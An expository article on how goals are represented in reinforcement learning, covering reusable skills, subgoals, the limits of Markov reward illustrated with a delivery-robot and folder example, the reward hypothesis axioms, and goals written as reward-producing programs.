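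Giving the agent single actions as well as doorway options removed this long-term loss but reduced the early advantage. In theory, an agent with both will eventually learn the optimal policy. But Sutton and colleagues cite work by Hauskrecht and colleagues in which extra options slowed planning that started from optimistic estimates.

Andre and Russell report that their method made learning faster and let an agent transfer skills between two versions of the taxi task. Because the tasks were closely related, the result is better evidence that a subtask can be reused when its surroundings change than when the subtask itself changes. The twelve-colour task of Kobayashi and colleagues is a harder test because their agent reused subgoals from recordings that covered only six colours, but the individual subgoals still stayed the same.

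A fixed skill can fail when the setting changes in a way its designer didn't anticipate. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a pretrained skill for opening doors. It saves the agent from learning the movements itself, but it may fail on a stuck door that has to be pushed and jiggled, which a flexible low-level policy could learn to do. Suppose the skill works on 98% of ordinary doors and never on stuck ones. A robot that has to pass through five ordinary doors succeeds about 90% of the time. If each door has a 10% chance of being stuck, this falls to about 53%.

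The designer could retrain the skill on stuck doors. But if the new version takes ten steps longer at every door, a parent task that learned its values with the old version may send the robot through a door when going around would now be quicker. The correct values for the parent task depend on how long the skill takes, how often it works and where it leaves the robot, but not on how it opens the door.

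## What can richer goal representations express that subgoals cannot?

A list of subgoals can describe more than one way of doing a job. *General agents contain world models* (2025) combines sequences of subgoals into composite goals, which an agent achieves by completing the subgoals of any one sequence in order. The delivery robot's goal could be "pick up the parcel, pass through the south doorway, deliver it" or the same sequence with the north doorway. The robot can finish every item in both sequences, but many objectives have no end point. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, reports that all the methods it reviewed used goals whose completion an agent can assess from a single state.

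### Objectives that aren't states to reach

Some objectives, such as "always stay off wet squares", require the agent to keep something true, so there is no point of completion for even a better sensor to detect. The robot can learn from a penalty for driving onto a wet square, but discounting can distort that penalty. Suppose driving onto a wet square ends the run and carries a penalty of 1. Plan A always takes the robot onto a wet square on its 100th action. Plan B has a 1% chance of doing so on the first action and no chance afterwards. At γ = 0.9, the expected penalty is 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003, for plan A and 0.01 for plan B, so the robot prefers the plan that always fails. Without discounting, the expected penalties are 1 and 0.01, and the robot correctly chooses plan B.

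Other objectives are to do as much of something as possible. A designer could replace "deliver as many parcels as you can" with the subgoal "deliver 20 parcels", but the robot would have to count its deliveries. It would also have no reason to deliver a 21st parcel, and it could not succeed on a day with only 15. A reward of 1 point per delivery avoids these problems, because the robot always gains from another delivery and doesn't need to remember how many it has made.

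A designer may also want to trade one aim against another, such as speed against avoiding scraped door frames. The check "at most 20 actions and at most one scrape" accepts a delivery with 20 actions and one scrape but rejects one with 21 actions and no scrapes. If each action adds 1 penalty point and each scrape adds 3, the totals are 23 and 21, so the second delivery is better. The designer still has to decide how many actions a scrape is worth, because sensors can't measure that.

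To limit risk, an agent often needs memory as well as a numerical reward. Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. The first always takes 20 minutes, while the second takes 10 minutes nine times out of ten and 100 minutes otherwise. The second route averages 19 minutes, so a robot that loses a point per minute will choose it. If the designer cares only that parcels arrive within 30 minutes, the robot needs a clock in its state and a reward for arriving on time. It will then prefer the first route, which is always on time.

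*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which an agent must remember an earlier reward to limit risk. The agent first receives 0 or 1 point by chance, then chooses whether to take 0 or 1 more. Suppose the two chance outcomes are equally likely. If the agent always takes the extra point, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it remembers the first reward and takes the opposite amount, its total is always 1. A designer who scores policies by subtracting four times the variance from the mean would give the first policy 0.5 and the second 1.

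Finally, people care how an agent reached a result. A delivery robot may end in the same state whether or not it drove through a private office on the way. One bit of memory is enough to distinguish the two cases, provided that the robot can recognize the office. "Deliver the parcel without frightening anyone" is harder, because the robot can't record whether it frightened someone until a person has written a test for that.

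### Comparing goal languages

Abel and Ho compare ways of writing goals using the distinction between syntax and semantics from linguistics. The *syntax* of a goal is the form in which an agent stores it, and its *semantics* is the behaviour it calls for. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Rewards get their meaning from the preferences they produce among policies. Abel and Ho can therefore separately ask which preferences each way of writing goals can express and which computations it makes easy.

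The table gives some of their ratings. A *Markov reward* depends only on the latest step.

| Goal language | Expressivity | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-state sets in first-order logic | Same as Markov reward | Conditions combine through "and", "or" and "not" |
| Markov reward | The standard for comparison | Supports dynamic programming |
| Distributions of future reward | Same as Markov reward | Can help generalization |
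| Average reward per step | Greater | Harder to compute than discounted reward |
| "Good enough" goals (satisficing) | Greater | Unknown |
| Temporal logic and reward machines | Greater, including time and patterns of events | Conditions combine through "and", "or" and "not" |
| Reward-producing programs | Greater, including time | Varies |

*Dynamic programming* means using the Bellman equation to calculate the values of states. It works with Markov reward because the past doesn't affect how much reward the robot can get from its present state. The robot can therefore store one value for each state instead of one for each history.

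The first row of the table needs some qualification, because sets of goal states are no more expressive than Markov rewards and are less expressive for graded objectives. A designer can turn any set of goal states into a Markov reward, but can't turn a penalty of 0.01 per scrape into a set of goal states.

Distributional methods represent the whole distribution of possible returns. An agent that compares only the averages has the same preferences as an ordinary agent, although the extra detail may help it generalize. An agent that used the full distributions to avoid bad outcomes would have a different objective. Abel and Ho rate risk-sensitive goals, as well as goals that set limits or rank several aims in strict priority, as more expressive than Markov reward.

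Temporal logic can express the order of events, and a reward machine can track them. But a formula alone is either true or false, so it can't specify how large the penalty for a scrape should be. A reward machine can, because each of its transitions can give any numerical reward. A machine with only one state is an ordinary reward function, so reward machines can express everything that Markov reward can, and more. Dynamic programming still works once the machine's state is included in the agent's state.

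*Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses combinations of finite-state machines as goals for a single policy. A neural network turns each combination into a vector that the policy receives as input, so each action can depend on the whole task. The paper reports strong generalization to new kinds of task without further training. Like the other methods based on finite-state machines, this one needs someone to supply a function that recognizes the relevant events.

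A finite-state machine can't count without limit. Suppose the robot must bring back exactly one empty crate for each full crate it took out. If it may have up to 100 crates outstanding, the machine needs 101 states to track them. If there is no maximum, no finite machine is large enough, but a program can track them with a single counter.

Preferences over policies are the most general of the languages compared here, because a designer can list which policies are acceptable. However, the list can be impractically long. A robot that moves among 200 squares and has six actions available in each has 6²⁰⁰ policies that pick one action per square, a number with 156 digits.

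### A task that no Markov reward can state

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some preferences over policies have no matching Markov reward. Its simplest example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state.

Suppose a robot alternates between desks A and B forever, whatever it does there. At each desk, it leaves a red or blue folder. The two desks must get different colours, but either one can get red. The robot's state is just the desk where it is standing, and its policy assigns one colour to each desk.

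Let r(A, x) be the reward for leaving colour x at desk A, and let r(B, y) be the reward for leaving colour y at desk B. If the robot starts at A, the discounted numbers of visits to the desks are

w_A = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …  and  w_B = γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …

These weights are the same for every policy, because the colours don't affect where the robot goes. The value of leaving x at A and y at B is therefore

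V(x, y) = w_A r(A, x) + w_B r(B, y)

Adding the values of the two acceptable policies gives

V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = w_A [r(A, red) + r(A, blue)] + w_B [r(B, red) + r(B, blue)]

The two unacceptable policies have the same sum, since they also use each colour once at each desk:

V(red, red) + V(blue, blue) = w_A [r(A, red) + r(A, blue)] + w_B [r(B, red) + r(B, blue)]

If both acceptable policies were worth more than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger than the second. The sums are equal, so no choice of rewards can rank the policies this way.

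Suppose the designer gives 1 point for a red folder at A and 1 for a blue folder at B. Over a single round without discounting, red then blue earns 2 points, and using the same colour twice earns 1. But blue then red earns 0, although it is just as acceptable as red then blue.

The obstacle disappears if the robot remembers one action. If its state at B includes the colour it has just left at A, the designer can give 1 point for leaving the other colour at B. Both acceptable policies then earn 1 point per round, and both unacceptable ones earn 0. A reward machine could do the same with one state for "red at A" and another for "blue at A".

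### How general is the limit?

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact test for whether some reward makes all the policies in a given set optimal, and no others. Such a reward exists only if the set consists of every policy that chooses from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. In the folder example, each desk's list would have to include both red and blue. A policy that leaves red at both desks also follows those lists, so it would be optimal too.

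"Always go in the same direction" fails for the same reason. The menu for each square would have to contain all four directions, so a robot could go north from one square and east from the next. Markov reward also cannot make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. All three moves would have to be on the menu, so always playing rock would also be optimal.

According to Abel and Ho's summary of the 2021 theorem, every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that reward can't express. The original theorem establishes this only for some environments. An environment with one state is an exception, because a designer can reward any set of actions equally and leave the others unrewarded.

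Reward can also sometimes rank the good policies above the bad ones without ranking all the good ones equally. Suppose every arrangement of folders is acceptable except blue at both desks. No reward can make the three acceptable policies equally good and better than the fourth. But a reward of 1 for each red folder gives the acceptable policies 2, 1 and 1 points per round, without discounting, and the unacceptable one 0. This is enough if the designer only wants the robot to avoid the bad policy, but not if the robot should also be indifferent among the others.

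To see how often reward fails, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions. They sampled 200 sets for each version of the environment or task. In nearly all versions, reward could express some of the sets but not all. It failed more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The experiment shows that other tasks have the same problem as the folder task, but it can't estimate how often designers will meet the problem, because they don't choose objectives at random.

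Designers can check whether a reward can express a particular task. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that takes a model of the environment and a list of acceptable policies, then either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It compares each acceptable policy only with policies that differ from it in a single state, rather than with every unacceptable policy. For a robot with 200 possible squares and six actions, that is at most 1,000 comparisons per acceptable policy.

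The researchers tested a reward designed this way on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were very cautious near the fire. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of them with the designed reward, but settled on slightly different behaviour with an ordinary reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The comparison favours the designed reward because the researchers built it from the desired policies. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both, so a designer may need to know where the agent will operate.

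### When is reward enough?

Bowling and colleagues start from what someone wants instead of from a list of policies. They represent a goal as preferences among histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and among gambles over those histories. They then prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences exactly if the preferences satisfy five axioms, and only then:

- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
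- *Transitivity*: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: giving A and B the same chance of being replaced by C doesn't reverse the preference between them.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step t before two histories multiplies the difference in how good they are by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step.

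The first four are the axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern used to show when preferences amount to maximizing the average of some score, called *utility*. The fifth makes it possible to build that score one step at a time. If u(h) is the utility of history h, and step t comes before it, then

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Each step has its own reward and discount. When all the discounts are equal and less than 1, the return is the ordinary discounted return. Other patterns of discounts can represent tasks that end and tasks where performance is measured by average reward.

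The folder task violates the fifth axiom. At B, a blue folder is better than a red one if the folder at A was red, but worse if the folder at A was blue. Multiplying a difference by a number between 0 and 1 can shrink or remove it, but can't reverse it.

If the reward may depend on the whole history, the first four axioms are enough. The reward for each step is then simply the change in utility that it causes:

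r(t after h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

This extends the fix of remembering the first folder to any history, but it can require far too much memory. If the robot visits 20 desks and chooses between two colours at each, there are more than a million possible histories. A well-chosen memory can be much smaller. If the reward is for choosing an even number of red folders, for example, the robot needs to remember only whether the number so far is odd or even.

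Some objectives break the other axioms, and more memory won't help with those. Suppose the robot must make as many deliveries as possible while averaging no more than one scrape a day. It has three plans:

| Plan | Deliveries per day | Scrapes per day |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 | 1 |
| Fast | 8 | 2 |
| Careful | 4 | 0 |

The normal plan is better than the fast one because the fast one breaks the limit. Suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning and follows the careful plan on heads. If it follows the normal plan on tails, it averages 4.5 deliveries and 0.5 scrapes. If it follows the fast plan on tails, it averages 6 deliveries and 1 scrape, which is within the limit, so the fast plan is now the better choice for tails. Adding the same chance of a careful day to both plans reverses the preference between them, so this objective violates independence.

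A penalty for scrapes can't reproduce these preferences either. If each delivery earns 1 point, the normal plan scores higher than the fast one only when the penalty per scrape is more than 3 points, but it scores higher than the careful one only when the penalty is less than 1. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that *constrained* objectives, which maximize one quantity while limiting the average of another, can violate both independence and continuity.

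Anyone who refuses to risk an injury, however many deliveries are at stake, also violates continuity. Suppose a safe delivery is better than staying at the charger, which is better than injuring someone. Continuity requires some gamble between a delivery and an injury to be exactly as good as staying at the charger, even if the chance of injury has to be as low as one in a billion. A designer who rejects every such gamble can't put safety and deliveries on a single scale. Hausner (1953) dropped the continuity axiom and obtained utilities made up of several numbers instead of one.

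Completeness is controversial because a person may have no way to compare two outcomes, which is different from being indifferent between them. For example, someone may be unable to rank a just outcome against a merciful one, even after a small benefit is added to one of them. If they were indifferent, the added benefit would make them prefer that outcome. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that using a Markov reward rules out goals with incomparable goods, and that anyone who uses one should check whether that is appropriate.

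A common objection is that people's choices often break the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are distinct from the behaviour used to pursue them. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people's goals satisfy the axioms. The theorem assumes that these goals can be stated rationally.

The approach also cannot express preferences about what an agent would do in situations that never arise. Suppose a designer wants the robot to stop for a fire alarm, but no alarm ever sounds in its building. A robot that would stop and a robot that would ignore the alarm produce the same histories, so no reward based on experience can distinguish them, though a list of acceptable policies can. Bowling and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that policies with identical outcomes are equally good, but a designer who may later move the robot to another building has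 a practical reason to care about the difference.

### Goals as programs

Even when a reward function could state a goal, another form may be easier for people to write or for agents to reuse. In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) argue that reducing all goals directly to reward functions is insufficient, both for people who give goals to machines and for agents that invent goals to explore and learn. Abel and Ho give an everyday example of why form matters. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" call for much the same behaviour, but the second is a better starting point for a plan because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

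In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied the goals people invent for themselves. They placed participants in a simulated child's bedroom with balls, blocks and furniture, and asked each to create a single-player game with a score. The final collection contains 98 games. In one game, the player earns a point for each throw that hits a wall and comes back to their hands. In another, the player stands by the door and earns 10 points for each different object that lands in a bin.

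The researchers translated each game by hand into a small programming language based on one that planners use. Every program has a section that describes the play and one that calculates the score. It may also say how to set up the room and when the game ends. A simple throwing game looks for three events in order:

1. The player holds a ball.
2. The ball moves while the player isn't holding it.
3. The ball comes to rest in the bin.

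An interpreter turns the program into a state machine similar to a reward machine. It follows a recording of someone playing, tracks which parts of the program the player has satisfied, and awards points. A subgoal list could describe one successful throw, but the program can also count throws, require different objects, subtract points for mistakes and stop the game after 30 seconds.

The games shared many parts. After replacing specific objects with a general placeholder, the researchers found 126 kinds of condition. The five most common accounted for 47.5% of all uses, but half of the 126 appeared only once. A fixed set of common subgoals would therefore cover much of what people wrote but miss many of their more unusual ideas.

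Davidson and colleagues then built a system to invent new games. They scored each program on 89 features, such as its length and whether its parts fitted together. To learn how much each feature should count, they made 1,024 randomly damaged versions of each human-made program and trained a scoring function to prefer the originals. A search program then repeatedly altered and recombined games, keeping the highest-scoring game in each of 2,000 categories. The categories differed in features such as the number of throwing or stacking tasks.

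One hundred other people provided 892 sets of ratings for a sample of human-made and generated games, judging qualities such as fun, creativity and how human the games seemed. Generated games from the same categories as human-made ones showed no significant difference from the human-made games on any of the seven questions. Generated games from other categories were rated significantly less human-like and less fun to watch than either group. People also found them harder to understand.

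These results don't show that the system invents games as well as people do. The human-made games occupied only 47 of the 2,000 categories, so the favourable comparison covers a small part of what the system produced. Raters often disagreed, and finding no significant difference doesn't establish that the games were equally good. For human-likeness, the margin of error allows a difference about half as large as the one between human-made games and generated games from new categories. Games that scored higher on the system's own measure tended to seem more fun and human-like, but less creative.

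The study gives better evidence that programs can represent a wide range of playful goals, but the researchers had asked specifically for games with scores. They excluded games that were unclear or needed too much interpretation, as well as two that were too complex to model. They did not train agents to play the games, so the results don't show whether an agent could learn more easily from these programs than from a list of subgoals.

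### What richer goals cost

Richer goals usually need more tests. The interpreter for the bedroom games can check most of the conditions in its language, but Davidson and colleagues left out a few that were rare and complicated to check. When they had to simplify a check, they tried to make it miss real events rather than report false ones. They also doubt that a single program can represent a goal such as "I want to do well in school". Different people could turn it into programs about marks, friendships or effort, and the researchers suggest using a distribution over several programs. An agent would then need a rule for acting when those programs give conflicting results.

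Planning becomes harder as a goal depends on more of the past. A program with two counters that each run from 0 to 99 has 10,000 combinations of counts. A robot on 200 squares then has two million combinations of position and counts, each of which may need its own value. Neural networks can share information between similar combinations, but they may then assign similar values to counts that the program treats differently. Standard methods that maximize a single expected reward also don't apply directly to goals that don't satisfy the five axioms.

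A more detailed goal can be easier to reach. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024) describes an agent that cannot reach its coarse goal because the goal is too far from its usual behaviour. After the agent refines the goal, it can reach all the desired states through a series of simple changes to its policy. Some detail only adds cases to remember, though, so a designer has to distinguish it from detail that guides learning.

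A person can read every line of a program without grasping what it rewards. In one game that Davidson and colleagues' system generated, players throw dodgeballs into a bin and also put credit cards or CDs in it. The program multiplies the number of balls in the bin by the number of cards and CDs, multiplies the result by 40, and then adds a point for each ball thrown. A player who puts three balls in the bin but no cards or CDs scores only the points for throwing. Adding two cards earns the player another 240 points. Someone checking the program would have to work through such cases to notice that adding one card can be worth more than adding another ball.
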